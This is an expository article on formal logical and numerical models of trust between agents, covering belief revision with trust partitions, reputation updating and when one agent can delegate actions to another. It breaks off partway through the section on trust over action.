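# Modelling trust between artificial agents with belief states and preference orders, and when a machine's decisions can be trusted

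## States, beliefs, preferences and two kinds of trust

Formal models of trust specify, in logic or in numbers, when one agent can reasonably rely on another. In this literature, an agent is anything that has beliefs, prefers some outcomes to others and can act, such as a person, a firm or a program. The central case is delegation, where agent A, the truster, can let agent B, the trustee, choose an action on A's behalf, and A bears the consequences. The question is when A can safely do this.

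In some security protocols, two parties who want to exchange encrypted messages depend on a third to hand out the key. This makes sense only if the third party acts as they would have acted themselves. Aaron Hunter's *A Logical Approach to Promoting Trust over Knowledge to Trust over Action* proposes a way to decide whether an agent A can trust an agent B to act as A would. The answer depends on what A thinks is possible, what A considers B competent to judge, and what each of them wants.

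Agent A can trust agent B in two ways. Trust over knowledge is A's willingness to believe what B reports within some area. Most people trust a doctor about health but have no special reason to trust the same doctor about politics. Trust over action is A's willingness to let B choose, as when someone gives a personal assistant a credit card and leaves the purchases to them. A can have the first kind of trust without the second. A patient may believe everything the doctor says about cholesterol and still not want the doctor to order dinner, because the doctor would put health first on a night when the patient doesn't want to.

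Trust also differs from trustworthiness. The philosopher Carolyn McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the person who is trusted. Ideally the two go together, but people do trust swindlers, and they may not trust an honest stranger. A formal model that starts from A's beliefs and A's picture of B can show only whether trusting B makes sense given that picture. If the picture is wrong, A can reason correctly and still give the credit card to a thief.

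Many philosophers think trust requires more than this. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys several views. Annette Baier ties trust to the trustee's goodwill, and Katherine Hawley ties it to a commitment by the trustee. For Hawley, you are betrayed when someone you trusted lets you down, but merely disappointed when a shelf collapses under a vase. Paul Faulkner describes a thinner notion, predictive trust, which is relying on someone to do something and believing that they will. Hunter's model represents something close to predictive trust. It has no term for goodwill or betrayal, which makes it easy to apply to programs. Programs may qualify even on a richer view. Karen Jones holds that one can trust only things with wills, and writes that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted".

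### Scores and proofs

Stephen Marsh's doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), was an early attempt to turn trust into something a program could compute. Marsh gives each agent a number for how much it trusts each other agent, from −1 for complete distrust up to, but not including, +1. He excludes +1 because complete trust would be blind, and he holds that an agent that no longer considers the other at all is no longer trusting. Another number represents trust in a particular situation, since one may trust one's brother to drive to the airport but not to fly the plane.

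The simplest version of the calculation has two steps:

- Trust in this situation = utility × importance × general trust in the other agent.
- Cooperation threshold = importance × perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust).

The agent cooperates if its trust in the situation exceeds the threshold. For example, an agent might face a situation with utility 0.8 and importance 0.5, and a partner whom it trusts at 0.5 in general and rates at 0.7 for competence. Its trust in the situation is then 0.2. The agent cooperates if the perceived risk is 0.2, which gives a threshold of about 0.08, but not if the risk is 0.6, which raises the threshold to 0.25. Marsh put formulas of this kind into simple simulated agents that played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting even though both would gain if both cooperated.

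The arithmetic has weaknesses, several of which Marsh lists himself. Because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, an agent that distrusts its partner and expects a harmful outcome ends up with positive trust, behaviour that Marsh labels Machiavellian. The larger difficulty is that the numbers are an agent's own estimates, informed by experience, so a score above the threshold is a reason to go ahead but does not guarantee what the partner will do.

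Reputation scores, a more familiar relative of this approach, also summarise past cases. A seller's rating, for example, sums up what earlier buyers reported. Hunter cites similar work on web pages, which predicts whether one claim on a page is accurate from the accuracy of the others. Such scores are useful and improve with more data, but a seller may still earn excellent ratings on cheap goods and then fail to deliver the first expensive order.

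Hunter argues that when A delegates to B, the strongest guarantee A could have is a formal proof that B will always choose in line with A's preferences. Such a proof covers every situation A thinks possible, including ones that have never come up. It is harder to obtain than a track record, because A has to write down its own beliefs and both agents' preferences, and the conclusion is only as reliable as those premises. Hunter grants that in practice A would probably still learn about B's expertise from B's past actions, and the logic starts once A has that knowledge.

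### States and the ranking of actions

The logical models describe the world with a fixed list of basic facts, each true or false. A state is one way the world could be, defined by whether each fact on the list is true or false. Two facts give four states, and ten give 1,024.

Suppose the list has only two entries: R, "it is raining", and O, "the skylight is open". Each state's name is the set of facts true in it, so ∅, the empty set, is the state in which neither is true. The two available actions are opening the skylight and shutting it. Opening a skylight that is already open changes nothing.

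| State | Weather | Skylight | Opening leads to | Shutting leads to | A's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {R, O} | raining | open | {R, O} | {R} | worst |
| {R} | raining | shut | {R, O} | {R} | middle |
| ∅ | dry | shut | {O} | ∅ | middle |
| {O} | dry | open | {O} | ∅ | best |

The two columns about opening and shutting describe a transition system. Its graph has a point for each state and an arrow for each action an agent can perform in that state, leading to the state that results. There are eight arrows here, four of which lead back to the state they started from.

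The last column is A's preference order. A dislikes a wet floor, likes fresh air, and does not mind the weather as long as the skylight is shut, which is why {R} and ∅ tie. A preference order ranks all states from worse to better, allows ties, and leaves no two states incomparable. If A likes a second state at least as much as a first, and a third at least as much as the second, then A must also like the third at least as much as the first. Logicians call such a ranking a total preorder. It does not measure how much better one state is than another. A wet floor could be a minor nuisance or a disaster, so A cannot work out from the order alone how small a risk of flooding would be worth taking for some fresh air.

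Agents choose actions, though, and the ranking is of states. Hunter gets from one to the other by looking at where each action leads. At a given state s, A prefers action a₂ to action a₁ exactly when A prefers the state that a₂ produces from s to the state that a₁ produces from s. In symbols, with a(s) for the result of doing a in s:

a₁ <ₛ a₂ if and only if a₁(s) < a₂(s).

In state ∅, the weather is dry and the skylight is shut. Opening it leads to {O}, A's favourite state, and shutting it leaves the state at ∅, so A prefers to open. At {R}, opening leads to the worst state, so A prefers to shut. A's preferences over states stay the same, but its ranking of the two actions reverses with the weather.

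### Belief states and belief sets

Suppose A is away for the weekend, remembers shutting the skylight, and doesn't know whether it is raining at home. The states A thinks possible are then ∅ and {R}. This set of possible states is A's belief state, and the fewer members it has, the more A believes. An agent with an opinion on everything has a belief state with one member.

We can also describe A's opinions with sentences. A's belief set contains every sentence that is true in all the states A thinks possible. It contains "the skylight is shut" and "it is raining or the skylight is shut". It contains neither "it is raining" nor "it is not raining", because each is false in one of the two states. The belief set also includes every logical consequence of its sentences, so the model treats A as a perfect logician, which no real agent is. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading the belief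 set as what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has worked it out.

With ∅ and {R} both possible, A has no single best action. B is staying in the house and can see the sky. A can ask B whether it is raining and then work the skylight by remote control, which requires only trust over knowledge. Or A can leave the skylight to B, which also requires some idea of B's preferences, because B may see the rain but care more about fresh air than about A's floor. Hunter's model of action derives this second kind of trust from trust over knowledge and both agents' preferences.

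### Changing one's mind, and the Success rule

If A does ask, A has to fit the answer into what it already believes. Logicians call this belief revision. The standard account goes by the initials AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where striking out one norm may force changes elsewhere, and Gärdenfors had worked on conditional sentences. In their framework a revision operator takes a belief set K and a new sentence p and returns a new belief set, written K * p. A short list of rules says what a rational operator may do, and three of them carry most of the weight here:

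- Success: p belongs to K * p. The agent believes the new information.
- Vacuity: if K does not contain the negation of p, the agent simply adds p, along with whatever follows, and gives up nothing.
- Consistency: unless p contradicts itself, K * p contains no contradiction.

If p conflicts with K, the agent has to drop some of its beliefs, and the rules don't determine which. A second ranking of states, by plausibility, settles this. The states in the agent's belief state come first, and the others follow in decreasing order of plausibility to the agent. On learning p, the agent moves to the most plausible states in which p is true. *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018) draws on a proof by Katsuno and Mendelzon that every AGM operator corresponds to plausibility rankings of this kind.

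Suppose A has seen a forecast and now believes that the weather is dry and the skylight shut, so its belief state is just ∅. A simple way to rank the other states, which Hunter borrows from Dalal, is to count the facts on which each differs from what A believes. {R} and {O} then tie for second place, and {R, O} comes last. When A learns that it is raining, only {R} and {R, O} are consistent with this, and A moves to {R} because it is more plausible. A now believes that it is raining but still believes that the skylight is shut.

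The plausibility and preference rankings are separate inputs to the model, but they are easy to mix up because both are total preorders over the same four states. A ranks {R, O} last in both, while {O}, A's favourite state, is only second in plausibility.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Success is the most controversial of the basic rules for revision. An agent might reasonably find some statements so implausible that nothing could make it believe them. Still, the rule is sensible when the agent has good reason to rank the new information above its old beliefs, such as when it has clearly observed something itself. The rule breaks down when the information comes from somebody else, because the revision operator takes only a belief set and a sentence as inputs, with no place to enter who said the sentence.

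Booth and Hunter describe a patient wearing a necklace who sees a doctor about trouble breathing. The doctor examines the patient's throat, diagnoses a viral infection, and adds that the jewel in the necklace is not a diamond. Under the Success postulate, the patient would believe both statements. A sensible patient accepts the diagnosis and more or less ignores the remark about the jewel, even if the doctor made it sincerely.

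Booth and Hunter reject a weaker rule, kept by Fermé and Hansson in their earlier work on revision, that requires Success only for reports that do not contradict what the agent already believes. They are right to reject it. In the necklace example, a patient with no opinion about the jewel would have to adopt the doctor's, merely because it contradicted none of the patient's beliefs. Sorting reports into credible and incredible ones, and accepting or refusing each as a whole, does not help much either, because the doctor may mention the infection and the jewel in one sentence, and the patient ought to believe only the part about the infection.

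The patient needs a way to weaken a report before acting on it. Fermé and Hansson had already proposed a general method, called selective revision, in which A replaces the report p with a sentence f(p), in the intended cases no stronger than p, and then revises by f(p) in the ordinary way. Their method leaves open how A should choose f. Booth and Hunter derive f from a trust partition, which divides the states into groups according to which states A trusts B to tell apart.

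## Which distinctions another agent is trusted to draw

A trust partition divides the states into groups called cells, with each state in exactly one cell. A has one partition for each agent who might report something. A trusts B to tell apart states in different cells but not states in the same cell, so any report from B that supports one state equally supports the others in its cell. In the 2018 version of the model, A may switch to a different partition for B when A's own beliefs change, but the examples below need only one partition per reporter.

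The partition records A's opinion of B, which may be wrong. A patient who doesn't know that the doctor is also an expert on gemstones will still put "diamond" and "not a diamond" in the same cell.

*Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter 2014), the first version of the model, uses a partition of states rather than a simpler list of facts on which A trusts B, because the limits of an agent's expertise do not always match the vocabulary. A doctor may be an authority on lung infections in factory workers but not in people aboard a space shuttle. A partition lets A separate "infected" from "not infected" among the factory states and leave the two together among the shuttle states.

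### The doctor and the jeweller

Booth and Hunter's patient needs two facts, "sick" (the patient is ill) and "diamond" (the jewel is real), which give four states. As before, each state's name lists the facts true in it. With a bar between cells, the patient's two partitions are:

- Doctor: {sick, diamond}, {sick} | {diamond}, ∅
- Jeweller: {sick, diamond}, {diamond} | {sick}, ∅

The patient initially believes that they are healthy and the diamond is real, so {diamond} is the most plausible state. The states {sick, diamond} and ∅ tie for second, and {sick} comes last.

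When B reports a sentence p, A takes three steps:

1. Find the states in which p is true.
2. Widen the report to every cell that contains at least one of those states. Booth and Hunter write the result as Π[p], where Π is the partition.
3. Among the states in Π[p], keep the most plausible. These are A's new belief state.

Step 2 produces the weaker sentence f(p) used in selective revision, and step 3 is ordinary AGM revision. The table applies the steps to three things the doctor might say.

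| The doctor's report | True in | After widening | Most plausible | The patient now believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are sick" | {sick, diamond}, {sick} | {sick, diamond}, {sick} | {sick, diamond} | sick, real diamond |
| "That is not a diamond" | {sick}, ∅ | all four states | {diamond} | healthy, real diamond (no change) |
| "You are sick and that is not a diamond" | {sick} | {sick, diamond}, {sick} | {sick, diamond} | sick, real diamond |

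Ordinary revision gets the last row wrong. With the widened report, the patient accepts the half about health without having to decide in advance how to split the sentence. If the jeweller says the same thing, the widened report contains {sick} and ∅. The patient finds ∅ more plausible, and so ends up believing they are healthy and wearing a fake.

### How much trust, and what it guarantees

The trivial partition is one extreme, with all states in a single cell. Any report then widens to the whole set of states, and the most plausible of these are the ones A already believed in, so B cannot change A's mind about anything. The unit partition is the other extreme and puts each state in its own cell. Widening then adds nothing, and A revises by whatever B says, as the Success rule requires.

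Between the extremes, one partition is finer than another, or refines it, if each of its cells fits inside a cell of the other. Booth and Hunter read this as breadth of trust, so A trusts the agent with the finer partition to draw every distinction that A trusts the other to draw, and perhaps more. Some partitions can't be compared this way, such as the doctor's and the jeweller's, because neither refines the other.

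The same report, once widened, is at least as strong when it comes from the more broadly trusted source, but it does not always leave A with a larger belief set. Hunter and Booth's *Trust-Sensitive Belief Revision* (2015) states as a proposition that it does, and the doctor example refutes this. If a stranger whom the patient trusts about nothing says "you are sick", the patient goes on believing "I am healthy". If the doctor says it, the patient drops that belief, so the patient's belief set after the doctor's report does not contain the one after the stranger's. The 2018 paper does not include the proposition.

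More trust can even leave A with fewer opinions. Suppose someone the patient trusts completely says only "either you are sick or that is not a diamond". This rules out {diamond}, and the next most plausible states, {sick, diamond} and ∅, are tied, so the patient no longer has a view on either question.

The main mathematical result of the 2018 paper is a representation theorem. Booth and Hunter list nine rules for how A's beliefs respond to reports from B, none of which mentions partitions or trust, and prove that A obeys all nine exactly when A behaves as if it had a partition and an AGM revision operator and followed the three steps above. The rules are:

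- Closure, Consistency and Extensionality: A believes all the consequences of its beliefs, falls into contradiction only if the report is itself contradictory, and responds in the same way to two wordings of the same report.
- Proxy success: for every report there is some sentence, implied by the report and possibly weaker, that A does come to believe, and that would have had the same effect had B reported it instead.
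- Disjunctive factoring: after "p or q", A believes what it would have believed after p, or what it would have believed after q, or exactly what those two belief sets have in common.
- Disjunctive inclusion: if A still thinks p possible after "p or q", then A would also believe after p everything it believes after "p or q".
- Disjunctive extension: if A believes p false after "p or q", then adding a further alternative, "p or q or r", does not make p possible again.
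- Disjunctive equivalence: if B replaces each alternative in an "or" report with one that has the same effect on A, the whole report keeps its effect.
- Deficit makeup: if A would believe after q everything that it would believe after p, then some sentence at least as strong as p has the same effect as q.

Proxy success replaces Success. The proof also shows how an observer could recover the partition from A's behaviour. Two states are in the same cell exactly when A would respond in the same way to a complete description of each. The doctor's reports "sick, with a real diamond" and "sick, with a fake" leave the patient with identical beliefs, so the observer can tell that the patient doesn't trust the doctor about diamonds. The observer can't recover the whole plausibility ranking this way. The state {sick} is never the most plausible in its cell, so no report from the doctor would reveal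 how far down the patient ranks it.

All nine rules concern revision, in which A corrects its beliefs about a world that hasn't changed. But a doctor may report a change, such as last week's infection clearing up. Logicians handle such reports with a separate operation, belief update, which has its own rules. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) extends the idea of accepting only part of a report to belief update, and builds on the selective revision method that Booth and Hunter used.

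### Trusting someone on a question

A takes a report at face value when widening leaves it unchanged, which happens when the states in which it is true make up whole cells. If the states in which p is true make up whole cells, so do the states in which "not p" is true, because they are the remaining cells. So if A would take B's word that p is true, A would also take B's word that p is false, which means this kind of trust covers the whole question of whether p is true.

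Booth and Hunter show that this symmetry distinguishes partitions from other reasonable ways to weaken a report before revising by it. Among the methods that satisfy a short list of standard conditions, such as that the weakened report follows from the original and that weakening it again has no further effect, the symmetric ones are exactly those that come from a partition. Liau had already proposed symmetric trust as an axiom in 2003, in a logic where A's trust in B is a relation to sentences and involves no partition.

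Partitions also appear in work on expertise. Singleton (2021), in *A Logic of Expertise*, calls a source an expert on p if, in any possible state, it could correctly determine whether p is true. Singleton assumes that an expert on p is also an expert on "not p", and that an expert on several sentences is an expert on their conjunction. Any collection of topics that meets these conditions corresponds to exactly one partition. Equivalently, a source is an expert on p if it would know p in every state where p is true.

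Expertise in this sense is a fact about B, whereas the trust partition is A's opinion. Singleton's notion of soundness connects the two. A report is sound if it is true once we ignore the parts outside the source's expertise. In Singleton's example, an economist who is an expert only on the economy says that vaccination will help the economy and will cause health problems. The economist is right about the economy but wrong about health, so the report is false but sound. This gives A a good reason to widen B's reports, because if B is honest and A's partition draws no distinctions that B cannot draw, every widened report is true, even when the original is false.

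A more serious objection is that being in the same cell is transitive, so if A trusts B neither to tell s from t nor to tell t from u, then A cannot trust B to tell s from u. Perception doesn't work this way. Someone judging bathwater by hand may be unable to tell 36 degrees from 37, or 37 from 38, and so on up the scale, but still easily tell 36 from 50. Booth and Hunter accept that transitivity would be doubtful as a claim about B's senses, but reply that the partition represents A's view of B's expertise. They argue that if A thinks B can't tell s from t, then whenever B says "s", t is equally likely from A's perspective.

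This reply works for the doctor and the jeweller, where the boundaries fall between subjects, but I don't think it works for the bathwater. A may know that B's hand is accurate to within a degree, and A's view of B then has the same non-transitive structure as B's perception. Any partition misdescribes that view, because A must either put all the temperatures in one cell, and so refuse to believe B that the water is scalding, or draw a boundary somewhere, say between 39 and 40 degrees, and so trust B completely to tell those two temperatures apart.

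### The dead battery

Even if A's trust in B is symmetric, A may respond asymmetrically to B's reports. Booth and Hunter show this with the example of a lamp that takes two batteries. It shines brightly if both work, dimly if only one does, and not at all if neither does. A supplies one battery and B, an adversary, supplies the other. B tests the lamp in private and then tells A whether B's battery works.

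Let a stand for "A's battery works" and b for "B's battery works". A believes a and has no opinion about b, so {a, b} and {a} tie as the most plausible states, with {b} and ∅ tied behind them. All that B can observe is how bright the lamp is, so A's partition for B has three cells:

{a, b} | {a}, {b} | ∅

Suppose B says "my battery works". This is true in {a, b} and {b}, which lie in the bright cell and the dim cell, so the widened report covers every state except ∅. The most plausible of these are {a, b} and {a}, which is what A already believed, so A learns nothing. B may have seen a dim light and assumed that the working battery was B's own.

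Suppose B says "my battery is dead". This is true in {a} and ∅, so the widened report covers the dim and dark cells, which contain {a}, {b} and ∅. The most plausible of these states is {a}, so A comes to believe that B's battery is dead.

A takes neither report at face value, so the symmetry of trust holds. The difference comes from A's prior confidence in its own battery. A widens "my battery is dead" to "at least one battery is dead", and since A is sure that its own battery works, it concludes that B's is dead. Booth and Hunter also explain the result psychologically, suggesting that an adversary who started out confident in their own battery would admit it was dead only if they saw no light at all. That explanation fits the formal result less well, because no light would mean that A's battery was dead too, and A still believes that it works.

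The lamp is also a case that a list of trusted facts could not represent, because A trusts B to count the working batteries but not to identify them.

### Saying something else to be believed

B wants A to believe that B's battery works, but saying so has no effect. If B instead says "both batteries work", the report is true only in {a, b}, which is alone in its cell. A therefore accepts the full report, including that B's battery works.

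Booth and Hunter call a way of revising beliefs manipulable if B cannot convince A of something by saying it but can by saying something else. They show that trust-sensitive revision is manipulable in general, though not at the two extremes. With the unit partition, B can do no better than state the desired belief outright, and with the trivial partition, nothing B says makes a difference. They also prove that if A doesn't believe p after being told p, A won't believe p after being told "p or q" either, so B gains nothing by being vaguer.

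This is because each cell has a fixed conclusion that A would draw on learning that the true state is in it: both batteries work, only A's works, or neither does. Every report leads A to one of these conclusions, or to what several of them have in common. B's report only selects among them, and the plain statement "my battery works" selects two at once.

Booth and Hunter consider this neither surprising nor undesirable, since trusting someone to draw a distinction means accepting what follows from it. They have a point if B is honest, because B can then convey that the lamp was bright by reporting everything it revealed. But B is an adversary in their example, and A believes "both batteries work" just as readily if B saw a dark lamp. The partition represents what A thinks B is able to know, but not whether B would say it. Hunter had already made this distinction in 2014, noting that if A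 suspects B of lying, A has little reason to believe any part of what B says, however expert B is.

### Several reporters at once

When the doctor and the jeweller speak at the same time, the 2014 version has A widen each report by the partition for its source and keep only the states that both widened reports allow. A believes both reports if the doctor says "sick" and the jeweller says "not a diamond", but neither if they swap subjects. The method fails when two sources contradict each other on a subject where A trusts both, because no states are left.

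To deal with this, A needs degrees of trust. Hunter and Booth's 2015 paper gives each reporter a distance between every pair of states, and the larger the distance, the more firmly A trusts that reporter to tell the two apart. A can choose a threshold and put two states in the same cell if the distance between them is no greater than the threshold. Raising the threshold produces coarser partitions.

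Their example has a general practitioner and a specialist, and two possible conditions, an ear infection and skin cancer. For the general practitioner, the distance is 1 between states that differ only on skin cancer and 2 between any other two states. For the specialist, the distance is always 2. The general practitioner says that the patient has both conditions, and the specialist says that the patient does not have skin cancer.

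At threshold 0, A accepts both reports in full, and they contradict each other. At threshold 1, A no longer trusts the general practitioner about skin cancer, so it keeps only "ear infection" from that report and leaves the specialist's report unchanged. Only one state now fits both reports, an ear infection without skin cancer, and A adopts it. The general rule is to raise the threshold until the reports are consistent.

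Because one threshold applies to every reporter, a dispute between some of them can make A discard reports that nobody disputes. If two equally trusted specialists disagree about skin cancer, A has to raise the threshold to 2, which puts all states into one cell for every reporter. A then also discards the general practitioner's undisputed report about the ear.

The distance from x to z must be no greater than the larger of the distances from x to y and from y to z. The 2014 version required only the triangle inequality, where the direct distance is at most the sum of the other two, but that does not guarantee proper cells. If x and y are 1 apart, y and z are 1 apart, and x and z are 2 apart, then at a threshold of 1, x belongs with y and y with z, but x does not belong with z. The bathwater example has the same problem, which the stricter condition rules out by definition.

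People can sometimes establish together what none of them could establish alone. Hunter and Booth (2023), in *Joint Trust for Belief Revision*, describe a zoo where one keeper watches a sick animal on the first day and another watches it on the second. If the second keeper says that the animal has eaten, the manager should believe it. If that keeper alone says that the animal has not eaten, the manager should not believe it, because the animal may have eaten the day before. The manager should believe that the animal has not eaten if both keepers say so together.

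This breaks the symmetry between a sentence and its negation, so Hunter and Booth replace partitions here with a set of sentences for each reporter. A revises by the strongest sentence in the set that follows from the report. Partitions are the special case in which the set contains every sentence whose truth value is constant within each cell. Hunter and Booth define A as trusting B on a sentence if A believes it whenever B reports it or anything stronger. If A trusts B to tell birds from mammals but not one bird from another, and B reports "eagle", A should conclude "bird".

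The new framework handles the individual keepers but not the pair. The set for a group is the union of its members' sets, and each keeper's set contains only "the animal has eaten". Nothing in the union follows from "the animal has not eaten", so the manager has no statement to revise by. Hunter and Booth acknowledge that the framework does not capture some intuitions about joint trust, and they leave for future work the extra conditions it needs.

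Partitions do better with the joint report, provided that the list of facts separates the two days. Let the facts be "ate on day one" and "ate on day two", and suppose the manager trusts each keeper only about their own day. When both say "the animal has not eaten", the first report widens to "it did not eat on day one" and the second to "it did not eat on day two", which together give the right answer. But if the second keeper alone says "the animal has eaten", the report widens until it carries no information, because the manager can't rule out that the keeper is guessing about day one. As in a milder form of the lamp problem, the keeper has to say "it ate today" instead.

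### Learning whom to trust

So far A has had its partitions from the start. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, drop this assumption and let A work out who is competent from the reports. In their example, a reliable blood test shows that patient 1 has a certain condition. Dr A says that patient 2 has it too, and Dr B disagrees. A then learns that Dr A had earlier said patient 1 did not have the condition. Dr A was wrong about patient 1 and so is not an expert on the condition, which gives A a reason to side with Dr B about patient 2.

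Each possible world now includes the facts about each patient and, for every source, a partition representing that source's real expertise. Singleton and Booth assume that sources are honest, that their expertise is the same in every case, and that they make false reports only when they go beyond it. Under these assumptions, a single false report proves that the source lacks expertise on that question. The model doesn't allow for the occasional mistakes that real specialists make within their own field.

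Hunter and Tadey (2022), in *Trust Graphs for Belief Revision*, adjust trust gradually. In their example, A is away from a building and B, who is inside, reports on the lights in two rooms. B has made four reports that A later checked: the light is on in room 1 (true), the same again (true), the light is on in room 2 (false), and both lights are on (true). A gives each pair of states a starting weight of 4, the number of reports. A true report adds 1 to the weight of every pair in which the report is true in one state and false in the other, and a false report subtracts 1 from the weight of every such pair.

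| Pair of states | Weight after four reports | Resulting distance |
|---|---|---|
| both on / only room 1 on | 4 | 4 |
| both on / only room 2 on | 7 | 5 |
| both on / both off | 6 | 5 |
| only room 1 on / only room 2 on | 5 | 5 |
| only room 1 on / both off | 6 | 5 |
| only room 2 on / both off | 3 | 3 |

The weights do not satisfy the condition on distances, so A converts them. For each pair of states, A finds the largest weight along each chain of states from one to the other, and takes the smallest of these values as their distance. The chain from "both on" to "only room 2 on" through "only room 1 on" has weights 4 and 5, so the original weight of 7 between those two states becomes a distance of 5.

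At threshold 4 there are two cells, one with the light on in room 1 and one with it off. A has learned to trust B about room 1 and not about room 2, as the history suggests. But at threshold 3, A also trusts B about room 2 whenever the light is on in room 1, and at threshold 5, A doesn't trust B about either room.

Hunter's *Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief* (2024) drops topics and gives each reporter a single whole number. Lower numbers mean more trust, and A trusts anyone at 0 or below. Hunter sets out seven postulates for how the numbers change. An accurate report lowers the reporter's number, a conflicting one raises it, and nobody else's number moves. The remaining postulates require the size of each change to be the same for all reporters, whatever their current standing. It follows that just two positive whole numbers describe the entire process, a step s for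 each accurate report and a step w for each conflicting one:

new number = old number − s × (accurate reports) + w × (conflicting reports)

Hunter illustrates this with a crime scene. The investigator trusts Juan (−1) but not Alma (1). The investigator believes there is no crowbar in the house and has no opinion on whether someone forced the door. Alma reports that someone forced the door and that there is a crowbar. Juan reports that neither is true. The investigator then sees a crowbar in the living room.

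Let both steps be 2. Juan's report conflicts with the observation, so he moves from −1 to 1 and loses the investigator's trust. Alma moves from 1 to −1 and gains it. The investigator goes back over the reports, using only those from people trusted after the change, and then revises by the observation. Only Alma's report counts, so the investigator believes in the crowbar and that the door was forced, although nobody has checked the door.

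If Juan had started at −3, he would have ended at −1 and kept the investigator's trust despite his mistake. The investigator then revises by Alma's report, Juan's report and the observation, in that order. Hunter concludes that the investigator will believe there is a crowbar but the door was not forced. This is right if the investigator ranks states by counting differences, as in Dalal's method, which Hunter's software uses. But Hunter's formal definition requires a different family of operators, introduced by Darwiche and Pearl. Under one of their rules, an observation that contradicts the previous report cancels that whole report. The investigator would then discard what Juan said about the door too, and believe Alma that it was forced.

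The modeller chooses the steps. With s = 1 and w = 10, one conflict undoes ten accurate reports. No choice of steps makes recent reports count for more than old ones, because the formula only counts them, so a reporter with a long good record can start to mislead A and keep A's trust for some time. Reporters can also earn trust with uninformative reports. Hunter counts a report as accurate if it is consistent with the observation, so "the door was either forced or not" would have raised Alma's standing as much as a correct guess about the crowbar. *A Tool for Reasoning about Trust and Belief* (Hunter and Iglesias, 2024) describes stricter software that rewards a report only if the observation implies it. Alma's actual report would earn her nothing by that standard, since the crowbar doesn't settle the question of the door, but a statement that is true whatever happened would still earn trust.

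A single number also fails to record which distinctions an agent is trusted to draw, as the partition did. Because Alma was right about a crowbar, the investigator now believes her about doors and everything else. Hunter distinguishes trust in someone's knowledge from trust in their reliability, confines the 2024 operators to reliability, and leaves combining the two to future work. Other recent logics do not address how trust changes. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) attaches a set of trusted data to each belief to ask what an agent should believe given that set, but treats the procedure for changing the set as outside its scope.

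An agent can also update its trust using probabilities instead of fixed steps. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models an agent that has been told how a source produces its signals but gives this account a probability below 1, and has a rival theory of where the signals come from. Each signal changes both the agent's beliefs about the world and its trust in the account. Trust rises exactly when the signal was more likely under the account than under the rival theory. If the agent starts at 50 per cent and receives a signal with probability 0.8 under the account and 0.2 under the rival, its trust rises to 80 per cent. The size of the change depends on the signal. A sufficiently implausible report lowers the agent's trust in the source straight away, without a further observation, whereas Hunter's investigator would wait to see whether there was a crowbar.

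## From trusting what an agent knows to trusting what it does

All of these methods determine how far A should believe B. Hunter set trust over action aside in 2014, but returned to it in *A Logical Approach to Promoting Trust over Knowledge to Trust over Action*, presented in 2016 and published in 2017. In that paper, A already has a trust partition for B and wants to know whether to let B choose an action.

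In Hunter's running example, Alice and Betty have some snacks and utensils, and Alice must decide when to let Betty choose how to eat. Alice is the truster, A, and Betty is the trustee, B. Betty can eat candy with her fingers because it is solid, but yogurt makes a mess unless she uses a spoon. Alice, like a parent, will have to clean up.

### The action scenario

Hunter gathers the fixed parts of such a situation into an action scenario, ⟨Ag, Act, K, Φ, T⟩. The five parts are:

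- Ag, the set of agents. Here they are Alice and Betty.
- Act, the set of actions, with a transition system that gives their effects. There are four: eating candy with fingers (cf) or a spoon (cs), and eating yogurt with fingers (yf) or a spoon (ys).
- K, which gives each agent a belief state. A's is K_A.
- Φ, which gives each agent an AGM revision operator. Alice and Betty both use Dalal's, which counts differences between states.
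- T, which gives each agent a trust partition for every other agent. Π stands below for A's partition for B.

The list of facts is C ("there is candy"), Y ("there is yogurt"), and M ("there is a mess"). Eating a snack makes the corresponding fact false, and eating yogurt with fingers also makes M true. At the start, Alice and Betty know only that there is no mess, so each has the belief state {∅, {C}, {Y}, {C, Y}}.

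Betty trusts Alice completely and so has the unit partition for her, though this plays no part in whether Alice should trust Betty. Alice does not trust Betty to tell yogurt from candy. Her partition puts two states in the same cell if swapping one snack for the other turns the first state into the second. Among the states without a mess, the cells are:

∅ | {C}, {Y} | {C, Y}

Alice trusts Betty to know whether there are zero, one or two snacks, but not which snack it is when there is only one. The partition cannot represent the worry that Betty might confuse the two snacks when both are in front of her, because "candy and yogurt" is a single state regardless of which bowl she thinks holds which snack.

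### What each agent would choose

Preferences are added to the scenario. Below, <ᴬ is A's preference order over states. At state s, A ranks each action a by the state a(s) it leads to, and <ᴬₛ is this ranking. Anything A cares about must therefore be part of the resulting state. If Alice objected to using fingers as bad manners, even when it made no mess, the list would need another fact, such as "Betty has used her fingers".

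In Hunter's example, Alice prefers states without a mess, while Betty enjoys making one. The table shows the result of each action and how each agent ranks the actions.

| State | cf leads to | cs leads to | yf leads to | ys leads to | Alice's ranking | Betty's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | all tied | all tied |
| {C} | ∅ | ∅ | {C} | {C} | all tied | all tied |
| {Y} | {Y} | {Y} | {M} | ∅ | yf worst, others tied | yf best, others tied |
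| {C, Y} | {Y} | {Y} | {C, M} | {C} | yf worst, others tied | yf best, others tied |

The table assumes that trying to eat a snack that isn't there changes nothing. Hunter says only that the transition system may also encode preconditions, such as that there must be yogurt before anyone can eat it, but the table's assumption reproduces the paper's rankings for Alice.

A does not know which state is the real one, so A has a ranking of actions for each state in its belief state. Hunter calls the set of these rankings A's preference structure:

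Γ(A) = {<ᴬₛ : s ∈ K_A}.

Alice considers four states possible, but her preference structure contains only two rankings, because ∅ and {C} give the same ranking, as do {Y} and {C, Y}. The structure does not record which state each ranking came from. Two agents with identical preferences over states can have different preference structures, since they may consider different states possible.

### What A must expect of B

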